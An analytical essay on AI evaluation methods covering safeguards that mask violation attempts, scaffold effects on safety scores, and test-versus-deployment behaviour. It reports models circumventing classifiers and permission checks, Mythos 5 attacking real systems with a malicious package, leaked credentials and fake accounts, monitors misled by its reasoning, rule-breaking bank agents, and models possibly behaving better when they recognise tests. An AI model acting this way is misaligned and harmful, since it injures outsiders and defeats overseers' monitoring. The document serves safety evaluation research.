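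Suppose the router handles 2,000 requests, with these success rates:

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 90% of 900 | 40% of 100 | 85% |
| Larger model | 95% of 100 | 60% of 900 | 63.5% |

The larger model is better at both kinds of request but is still more than 20 points behind overall. A developer who replaced it with the smaller model on this evidence would make the product worse. More logs from the same router wouldn't help, because they would contain the same imbalance.

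If the logs record how hard each request was, the developer can compare the models separately on easy and hard requests, then average each model's results over the same mix of the two. With equal numbers of easy and hard requests, the smaller model succeeds 65% of the time and the larger one 77.5%. This adjustment works only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice of model and the chance of success. Each model must also have received some requests of each kind. If the smaller model had never received a hard request, the developer couldn't use the logs to estimate how often it succeeds on them.

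Frauen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a request's text and recorded context are enough for this kind of adjustment. Sending a small share of requests to a randomly chosen model removes this problem, for the same reason that adding a random signal to a feedback loop separates a component's behavior from its controller's. Even then, the measure of success can be wrong. If an AI judge prefers long answers, collecting more judgments gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

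Predicting the effect of replacing a component is harder for an agent than for a single request, because each action changes what the agent encounters next. Gonuguntla tested a shortcut for predicting the result of switching models partway through a task. The shortcut bases its prediction on how the second model did on the whole task by itself. Either the prediction or the real run was a success in only five cases, and the shortcut got all five wrong. It predicted failure for three runs that succeeded and success for two that failed. The models solved very few tasks in any condition, so five cases can't establish an error rate. However, the shortcut relies on recorded runs that never passed through the situations the switch created.

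*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains which questions a developer can answer from logs after changing a component. If the developer can show that the new component would have made the same decisions throughout a recorded run, the recorded outcome still applies, provided that nothing else has changed. If the new component would have ended the run early, the log can show what happened up to that point, and the developer has to decide how to count the unfinished task. If the agent would have carried on after a different decision, the log usually can't show what it would have done next. A developer who has saved the agent's state can then restart the run from the point where the decisions differ, which uses fewer resources than running every task again from the beginning.

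## Safeguards that hide what the model does

A record of outcomes can also mislead when one part of a system blocks another part's outputs. Many AI products include a guard, such as a filter that withholds some answers or a payment system that rejects transfers over a limit. If few violations get through, the model may rarely attempt them, or the guard may be blocking many attempts, as the filter in system X blocked its model's forbidden drafts.

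### One violation rate, many explanations

Suppose a model attempts a violation in a share p of its runs, and the guard stops a share s of those attempts. Then:

observed violation rate = p(1 − s)

Many pairs of p and s give the same observed rate. The table compares two systems that each produce about 100 violations in 10,000 runs.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt (p) | 2% | 50% |
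| Attempts the guard stops (s) | 50% | 98% |
| Observed violation rate | 1% | 1% |
| Rate with the guard removed | 2% | 50% |
| Rate with a guard that stops 90% of attempts | 0.2% | 5% |

Removing the guard doubles the violations in System 1 and multiplies them by 50 in System 2. Replacing it with the guard that stops 90% of attempts cuts violations to a fifth in System 1 but increases them fivefold in System 2. A tester who knows just the observed rate of 1% can conclude only that p is at least 1%.

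If the tester also knows s, they can calculate p by dividing the observed rate by 1 − s. This estimate is unreliable when the guard stops nearly all attempts, because a small error in s then causes a large error in p. For example, if the observed rate is 1%, p is 50% if the guard stops 98% of attempts and 25% if it stops 96%.

Counting the blocked attempts is more reliable. In 10,000 runs, System 2's guard would block about 4,900 attempts and miss 100, which gives a p of 50% without any estimate of s. But guards also block harmless actions, so someone has to check a sample of what they stopped. A guard that acts on the user's request leaves no attempt to count, because the model never answers. The share of sessions in which Fable 5's classifiers intervene is therefore not an estimate of p. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that these classifiers sometimes catch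 harmless requests. To find out what the main model would have written, a tester would have to send it the same requests without the classifiers.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same when the guard is removed. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives one answer, since the guard acts after the model has finished. But an agent learns that its action failed, and may then give up or try something else, so its later attempts partly depend on the guard.

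### A simulated bank

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, set out to measure attempts and completed violations separately. They gave two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, requests to move money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment into smaller ones. The experiment had three conditions:

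- **Text only:** the model had no tools and could only reply.
- **Blocking:** the model could make transfers, but the software stopped prohibited ones and recorded the attempt.
- **Permissive:** the software recorded prohibited transfers and let them go through.

Each model received five kinds of request in each condition, with 50 runs of each kind, for a total of 1,500 runs. The table shows how often the models attempted or completed a violation when they had tools.

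| Request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous (for example, calls the transfer an internal adjustment) | 85% | 76% |
| Complex (requires arithmetic first) | 82% | 57% |
| Claims administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

The attempt rate depends on the mix of requests as well as on the model. Llama broke the rules more often on plain requests than on ones that described an emergency.

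Yu and colleagues report that, on complex requests, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of runs when the software blocked violations and completed one in 41% of runs when the software permitted them. They conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the model's unsafe intentions. The two rates don't support this, because they come from different conditions. The 41% comes from the condition without enforcement, where nothing could have suppressed a violation. In the blocking condition, the software stopped every prohibited transfer by design, so the completion rate was zero.

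The gap may instead come from pooling the two tool conditions. The 41% can't be a share of the 50 permissive runs alone, because that would be 20.5 runs. Yu and colleagues give 100 as the number of runs for this comparison, which matches the two conditions combined. If Llama attempted a violation in 41 of the 50 runs in each condition, there would be 82 attempts in the 100 runs but only 41 completed violations, because only permissive runs could end in a completed violation. This would explain the whole gap, with Llama attempting violations equally often in both conditions. Yu and colleagues don't give the separate counts, so this is a reconstruction.

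If it is right, the experiment shows masking more clearly than the published comparison suggests. In the blocking condition, an auditor who read only the bank's ledger would find no violations by Llama on complex requests, even though it attempted them in 82% of runs. The auditor would also find none by Mistral on plain requests, where it attempted none.

If the reconstruction is wrong and Llama did attempt fewer violations in the permissive condition, the attempt rate in one condition is weak evidence of the rate in the other. One of the paper's examples gives some reason for concern. Asked to transfer $2,000, the agent began with a $1,000 transfer in the permissive condition and a $2,000 transfer in the blocking one. Yu and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely next word, and they report that the agent received the same information in both conditions, so its first action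 should have been the same. Either the set-ups differed in some way, or the models did not always give the same output for the same input, as Gonuguntla found with coding agents on a similar setting.

The comparison with the text-only condition has a different weakness. A model without tools can't make a transfer, so part of the rise from zero violations to as many as 85% results from the experiment's design. Comparing what the models wrote with what they did is more informative. In the text-only condition, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, but it often broke them when it had tools. Its written answers were therefore a poor guide to its actions, perhaps because having tools changed how it treated the rules.

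The abstract states that both models complied perfectly in text, but the results contradict this for Mistral. Without tools, it gave rule-breaking advice on 18% of complex requests, 18% of emergency requests and 2% of requests that claimed authority. Its violation rate on emergency requests was the same with tools.

Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, and both are far less capable than current models. Yu and colleagues used only one task and wrote the requests as stress tests. Their percentages therefore do not estimate how often a current assistant would attempt a violation in ordinary work.

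Anthropic has some evidence of that kind from monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. The model's system card reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started other agents with permission checks disabled. These made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. The figure covers ordinary use, but it includes only the cases the monitoring caught, so the true rate could be higher.

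### Safeguards around the model and inside it

Anthropic's latest pair of products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, makes it possible to study one model behind different safeguards. Fable's safeguards on cybersecurity and biology allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

According to the system card for the previous pair, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's underlying capabilities and Fable 5.1 to measure what general users would experience, and noted which one each test covered. In assessing chemical and biological risk on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Testing Fable 5.1 alone could not have shown how much those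 safeguards had to block.

Mythos 5.1 still has some restrictions, though. One passage of the system card says it has no safeguards, but another calls its safeguards "more permissive" than Fable's. It was also trained to refuse some requests, and the effects of that training are in its weights. A refusal can hide an ability, because the tester doesn't learn whether the model could have done the task.

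Anthropic therefore also has a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, and some outside testers receive a version without the training against harmful behaviour. On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy to show differences between strong models. Even a conclusive result would not show how often the released model would agree to run such a campaign, because the helpful-only version was trained differently.

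OpenAI also counts the model's own refusals as one layer of its safeguards. It reports that, in tests with requests for forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Suppose each model answered every request it didn't refuse, and a separate filter checked the answers. To hold the success rate to 1% of all requests, the filter would have to stop 97.6% of Sol's answers but 88.2% of Astra's. A tester who saw only the final 1% would not know that Sol's result depended much more on the filter.

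A guard can also make people underestimate a model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a personal blog (paddo, 2026), reports that when Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, many users were convinced it had become less capable. An outside benchmarking group found that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Users had noticed a real change in the product but wrongly attributed it to the model. The post also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the newer Fable 5.1 involved the fallback model. If so, testing only the main model would have missed all of them.

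### Testing with the safeguards off

In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can safely measure a model's hacking ability, and Zero Energy imitates a company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

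Constantin (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, this implies with 95% confidence a success rate of at least 78% in these conditions. The conditions favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

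The AI Security Institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. It warns in the abstract of its full report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. The institute therefore measured something close to the formula's p for this task and left s unknown. If safeguards can only hinder an attack, the public product's success rate on the same cyber range could be anywhere from zero to the rate without them.

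A separate test of the safeguards would narrow that range, but multiplying its result by that of the ability test could still give the wrong answer. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes separate tests of an earlier OpenAI model's abilities and of its safeguards. In the ability test, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts. If a guard had a 10% chance of stopping each step, and any stop ended the attack, only 0.9³², or about 3.4%, of otherwise successful attacks would finish. If a stop merely delayed the model, many more would. The share of requests that a guard stops therefore doesn't determine the share of attacks it prevents. Measuring the second share requires having the model attempt the simulated attack with the product's safeguards in place.

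Testing without safeguards carries its own risks. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during cyber tests that outside groups ran with reduced safeguards. In one incident, the AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and had disabled the cyber classifiers to measure underlying capability. Testers who remove a safeguard may need to isolate the test more strictly.

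### Choosing which system to test

The right system to test depends on the decision that follows.

| System tested | What the test measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Product with safeguards on | What users receive, including wrongly blocked work | How often the model attempts a violation |
| The same product, with blocked attempts recorded | Attempts and completed violations | What an agent would do next if an attempt succeeded |
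| The same model with outer safeguards off | The model's own behaviour and much of its ability | What the public product would let through |
| A version trained without refusals | More of the underlying ability | How often the released model would use it |

Testing only the protected product is the right choice for a customer who will use it as supplied and can't change the guard. If 1% of answers break a rule, that customer faces the same number of violations whether the product resembles System 1 or System 2. Testing the product also avoids combining two uncertain estimates, and it includes effects that a test of the main model alone would miss. For instance, Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's classifiers to block some harmless work, which matters to a biology teacher deciding whether to buy it.

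The difference between the two systems matters to the customer if the guard sometimes fails. Suppose the guard is down 1% of the time while the system keeps running. System 1's violation rate rises from 1% to 1.01%, but System 2's rises to 1.49%. A developer responsible for keeping the guard running therefore needs to know how many attempts it stops. So does anyone who plans to update the guard, put a new model behind it or give staff access without it.

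Results without safeguards also matter to people who will never use the product. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. This was a sensible response, because a company defending its network can't assume that an attacker's model will have OpenAI's safeguards. But to estimate how many attacks will come from people using the public version of Astra, the company would need results with the safeguards on.

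## Whether the surroundings change what a component does

A developer who has tested a model in one setting usually wants to apply the result to another, such as a product with different tools, a longer system prompt or several models working together. Whether the result still holds depends on what differs between the two settings.

### Function, inputs and consequences

Moving a model to new surroundings doesn't change its weights, so the same input still gives each possible output the same probability, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

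A component's surroundings change its inputs and the consequences of its outputs. A scaffold can add instructions, split a request into pieces or return search results, and the model responds to the text it receives. If the model writes a command to delete a database, nothing happens in a chat window, but an agent's software may run the command.

A formula separates the three. In surroundings S:

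rate of harm = Σ P_S(x) · π(y | x) · C_S(x, y), summed over all inputs x and outputs y

P_S(x) is how often the surroundings supply the input x, π(y | x) is the probability that the model responds to x with y, and C_S(x, y) is the chance that this response causes harm. Moving the model to different surroundings changes P_S and C_S but not π.

Suppose a model writes a forbidden command in response to 1% of plain requests and 30% of requests buried in long documents. In a chat product, 95% of requests are plain, the rest are buried in long documents, and nobody runs the commands. In an agent, requests are split evenly between the two types, and the software runs every command. The model writes forbidden commands 2.45% of the time in the chat product, where they cause no harm, and 15.5% of the time in the agent, where all of them do. A tester who knew the agent's mix of requests could predict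 its 15.5% rate from the separate 1% and 30% rates, but not from the chat product's 2.45% average alone.

The prediction is harder for an agent that takes many steps, because its own earlier outputs help to determine its later inputs.

### Six models in four set-ups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, kept the models and questions fixed and changed the scaffold. Every outcome was a written answer with no further effect, so the study tests the effect of changed inputs and leaves consequences aside. The six models, in their February 2026 versions, were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick. They answered questions from four benchmarks:

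- **BBQ:** 800 questions that test whether a model relies on social stereotypes.
- **TruthfulQA:** 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.
- **XSTest and OR-Bench:** 500 requests, some that a model should refuse and some that only look dangerous.
- **Sycophancy:** 500 questions of opinion from users who have described themselves, where the safe answer resists agreeing with the user.

Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons and can call a calculator, a text search or a scratchpad before it answers. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's draft, and the first may revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without access to the rest. A final call is given the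 original question and combines the workers' answers.

After exclusions, mostly for empty responses and for a batch that the wrong version of Gemini had answered, 60,112 scored answers remained.

| Set-up | Safe answers | Change from direct, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

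Gringras decided in advance to treat average effects within two points of zero as negligible, and ReAct and multi-agent both met that standard. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Much of that loss occurred because three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice and the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs. The input to the splitting step included the options in 75 of them, but at any given worker position, no more than five inputs did. The workers therefore answered an open question, and the final call had to turn their answers into a choice between A, B and C.

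To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into the workers' prompts for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered 91% of its loss, compared with 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none of Llama 4's smaller loss. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction may have helped by itself. Missing options are still the best explanation for most of the loss in three of the five models tested.

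### Large effects behind a small average

Map-reduce hardly changed the average result across models on the sycophancy benchmark, but it changed the results of individual models a great deal. The table leaves out Gemini, whose sycophancy answers came from the wrong version.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Safe answers, map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
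| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The average change is close to zero because the gain for Llama 4 cancels the loss for Opus 4.6, and the other three changes nearly cancel too. A developer who uses Opus 4.6 in this scaffold should still expect a loss of 16.8 points.

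Effects cancelled elsewhere too. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA but raised it by 8.4 points on XSTest and OR-Bench. The multi-agent scaffold had an average effect of less than a point, but it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer. On BBQ questions whose passage leaves the answer open, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The critic apparently pushed models towards "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer.

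It is less clear why Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions. Llama 4 gave so few safe answers when asked directly that it had little room to get worse. The models also wrote their own sub-questions, which partly determined what the workers read. When the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they didn't. Half of Opus 4.6's sets of sub-questions mentioned these, as did a quarter of Llama 4's. This difference fits the results for those two models, but DeepSeek's sub-questions mentioned them most often and it lost only 4.2 points. Gringras looked for the pattern after seeing the data and treats it as an association, not a cause.

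### Scaffolding or measurement

Gringras concludes that how testers measure safety matters more, on average, than the scaffold. The main evidence is a separate experiment in which five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On sycophancy, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% in multiple-choice form to 53.3% in open-ended form. It also rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA. On MMLU, a knowledge test used for comparison, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.2%.

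The format even changed which model scored best. On the multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 answered safely 57.1% of the time and Opus 4.6 42.1%. On the open-ended versions, the figures were 60.0% for GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for Opus 4.6. If a change of format can do this without a scaffold, a scaffold that changes the format partway through may lower a score without making the model treat users worse.

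However, the experiment changed the scoring along with the format. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so some of each gap may come from the judge. Gringras counts this as part of the measurement and doesn't claim that either format reveals the model's true level of safety. Scoring methods can distort results, since detecting refusals by keywords instead of with a model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

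Gringras also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. This is weaker evidence. Models answering directly gave safe answers to 33.8% of the sycophancy questions and 90.8% of the BBQ questions, so the benchmark was bound to explain much of the variation. Two of the three scaffolds had almost no effect on average, which keeps the scaffold's share low even though the third, map-reduce, led to one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

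The drop is real for a company that sends multiple-choice questions through map-reduce, whatever causes it. A company whose users ask open questions has much less reason to expect it, because those questions have no answer options to lose.

ReAct's average effect was small, but the model called a tool in only about a quarter of the runs with full logs. In the rest, it answered directly. The result is good evidence that a light scaffold makes little difference to written answers, but it provides little evidence about agents that browse the web or edit files.

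Another experiment in the study compared three chains that made the same four calls to a model but differed in how strongly they instructed it to check for bias. The chain with the mildest instructions changed no model's accuracy on BBQ by more than four points. The chain with the strongest lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points for Mistral. A few sentences in a scaffold's prompts therefore mattered more than the extra steps, and their effect again depended on the model.

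Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving that model out reduces the average loss under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, which doesn't change the conclusion. All the models are now older versions, and the effects may differ in size for their successors.

### Chemistry requests to science agents

Purpose-built agents can produce far larger changes. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested four OpenAI models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside five harnesses that other researchers had built for scientific work. Each model's weights were the same with and without the harness. They tried each request three times and counted it as successful if any attempt produced a harmful answer.

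The table shows how many percentage points each harness added to the success rate of direct requests, which used no trick or disguise.

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests, or one of 50. This rose to 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. The rise from one request to 36 is too large to be chance, though changes of two or four points could be, since they are one or two requests. No model gave more harmful answers in STELLA than it did alone, and GPT-6-Luna didn't give more in any of the five harnesses.

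These results show that harnesses do not always make models less safe, and that a model that refuses on its own will not always refuse elsewhere. When Lee and colleagues used adversarial prompts, some combinations became much less safe, including some in which direct requests had made no difference, and a few became safer.

To give a harmful answer, a model must be both willing to help and good enough at chemistry. A harness could increase either its willingness or its ability, so a rise in the success rate doesn't by itself show that the model refused less often. Lee and colleagues also don't know which part of a harness, such as its instructions, extra context, repeated calls or tools, is responsible for the rise. Separating their effects would require replacing individual components, as researchers have begun to do with other agents.

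Differences in method may help explain the contrast with the small average effects in Gringras's study. Gringras used simple scaffolds that mostly kept the benchmark's own instructions, and averaged the results across models and several kinds of question. Lee and colleagues used harnesses that describe the model's task as specialised scientific work, and reported each combination separately. Both studies found that a scaffold's effect on one model is a poor predictor of its effect on another.

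### Answers about actions

Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such tests don't support conclusions about agents built on the same model. Those conclusions depend on two assumptions. The first, which the paper calls scaffold-generalization, is that a model's answers to descriptions carry over to its behaviour in real situations when it has a scaffold. The second, situation-generalization, is that its behaviour in some real situations carries over to others.

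They mainly argue against scaffold-generalization. In one of their examples, a questionnaire states that a model works inside an AI company, that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow and that it has the opportunity to copy itself secretly, then asks whether it will do so. An agent in that situation would receive a stream of office material, including lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade and a folder of deployment files. Nobody would point out the opportunity or ask about it, so the agent would have to notice it and work out how to use it before its inclination to copy itself could matter.

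The outputs differ too. In the questionnaire, the model picks yes or no, whereas an agent with a keyboard and mouse can do most of what an office worker can do remotely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that an agent interacts with its environment over time, and that the scaffold organises its planning and reasoning. They also point out that a questionnaire relies on the model being able and inclined to report accurately how it would behave.

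In the formula, the description and the office material are different inputs, so the model's response to one doesn't determine its response to the other. The inference from one to the other therefore needs evidence, though it may still hold in some cases. Psychologists face the same problem with character questionnaires, so they check whether people who call themselves extraverted behave that way. AI developers could likewise compare a model's answers with what agents built on it do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their case is preliminary and that whether the answers generalise is an open empirical question. The answers did not generalise in the simulated bank, where Llama 3.1 gave no rule-breaking advice in text but often broke the rules when using tools.

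Testers can also measure consequences directly. In Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues' *Boiling the Frog* (2026), an agent edits files in a simulated office in response to a series of requests that starts harmlessly and later includes a risky one. A run counts as a failure only if a file ends up in a state the testers had defined as unsafe, whatever the agent wrote about it. The nine models tested failed 44.4% of the time overall in the testers' own minimal harness.

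Bisconti and colleagues then moved some of the models to commercial harnesses. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20.5% of the time in the original harness and 24.4% in Claude Code. GPT-5.3 failed only 3.8% of the time in the Codex harness, but it also made fewer of the harmless edits it was asked to make. An agent that does very little will rarely do harm, so a low failure rate is good evidence of safety only if the agent also completes its ordinary work.

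### From tested components to a working assembly

Engineers rarely test an assembled system from scratch. They test the components, then check how the components interact. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, set out two conditions for this to work:

1. A component's behaviour in tests must remain a reliable guide to its behaviour inside the system. Any departures must be limited, and engineers must be able to trace them to the way they integrated the component.
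2. Engineers must be able to work out the system's behaviour from the behaviour of its components and their specified interactions.

Both conditions are easier to meet when the connection between two components is a fixed specification, such as a voltage range or a file format. Testers can then cover the inputs a component will receive. AI agents instead connect through messages, which one agent writes while the system runs and another interprets. Testers can't list these messages in advance, so an agent may receive inputs unlike any in its tests. An agent with memory also changes between missions, even if nobody updates it. The second condition fails because nobody has specified the interactions. The control engineers' theorems about networks don't help here because they assume the engineer knows the relevant connections.

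One of the paper's scenarios has three agents that separately plan supplies, strikes and surveillance for a military operation. Each plan may be sound by itself, but the plans may conflict about where the forces will be and when. If each agent produces a sound plan 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three plans will be sound about 86% of the time. If the errors aren't independent, that figure could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how often the agents fail together. The chance that the plans are both sound and compatible could be much lower, and testing each agent alone can't measure it.

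Errors can also seem more authoritative as agents pass them on, and the arrangement of the agents can matter as much as the choice of model. In one experiment the paper describes, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. This shows that a system of safe components can be unsafe, but the 43% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary systems, because the attacker designed the combination to get round the models' refusals.

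Richard and colleagues suggest running the same scenarios on the assembled system while varying its design, and comparing the results with what the component tests predict. They would also reopen the safety case whenever someone adds or replaces an agent. Testing the assembled system may not solve the problem, because its results may vary too much between runs. They cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

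Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use the word "cascade" for a chain of interactions in which each component's effects alter what later components receive or do. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined messages as a mental health crisis. The company's server then passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic response. The system also files a formal report, so a remark about momentary stress becomes a high-priority case.

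This can happen without any component malfunctioning. The classifier may be accurate on the text it received, and the model may have followed the plan correctly, so an audit of either one alone could miss the problem. An audit of the whole chatbot could reveal the unwanted report but not whether to change the database, the classifier or the plan. A developer could find out by sending the employee's remark through the system without the added messages. Different companies may run the database, the classifier and the model, and Neumann and Singh point out that each usually sees and controls only its own part. Their example is hypothetical, and they don't estimate how common such cascades are.

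### What a model takes its situation to be

Whether a model's actions have real effects is part of its situation. Anything the model represents about this comes from its training and input, and can affect its output like anything else in the context. The model may therefore behave differently in a test than in ordinary use simply because it represents the situation as a test.

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. As is standard in such exercises, the models ran without the cyber safeguards used in the public products. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. Fifteen systems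 installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic suggested in July that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. This explanation implies that the model would have stopped if it had known the internet was real.

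Anthropic later tested the claim by restarting the model from points in the transcript with edited evidence. This method works only if the weights compute the same function in the rerun as they did in the incident. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation and concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

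In another experiment, Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each command from the incident, without what came before. The copies were much more likely than the original to take the results as signs of a real system. The weights and the results were the same, so the difference came from the rest of the input.

The other models responded to different facts. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model decided that it was working in a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. In most of the reruns it carried on attacking, so the fact that it stopped once is weak evidence that its belief had mattered.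 A single transcript, even one in which the model clearly explained itself, was again a poor guide to what the model would do under slightly different conditions.

The stated belief also affected other components. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. This is the kind of cascade Neumann and Singh describe, since the model's text is the monitor's input. By contrast, Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

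### Better behaviour or better recognition

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise to compare newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In every harmful run, the newer models had first correctly stated that the environment was simulated.

The test exaggerates the danger if the models would have held back on the real internet. The models stated that the environment was simulated before they took each harmful action, but this doesn't establish that they would have held back otherwise. If they made that statement in nearly every run, including harmless ones, it would precede every harmful action even if it had no influence. Mythos 5 had also made the same statement about the real internet.

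A model that recognises a test could also behave better than it would in use, and then the 30% would be too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a separate case, where the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

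Some evidence supports training as the explanation. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept separate from that training. But a model that was better at recognising tests might also do better on this one, so the result doesn't rule out test recognition as the explanation.

A sharper experiment would give the newer models the same task many times and randomly vary how much it looks like a test, from an obvious exercise to a convincing company network. If the models behave well because of improved training, harmful actions should stay rare throughout. If they behave well because they recognise tests, harmful actions should become more common as the task looks more real. If they misbehave only when they think nothing is at stake, harmful actions should become less common. The realistic versions are difficult because in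 a safe experiment the signs of reality are false, and a capable model may notice. The AI Security Institute's 43 runs avoided this problem because the internet access was real, but for the same reason they harmed outsiders. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.
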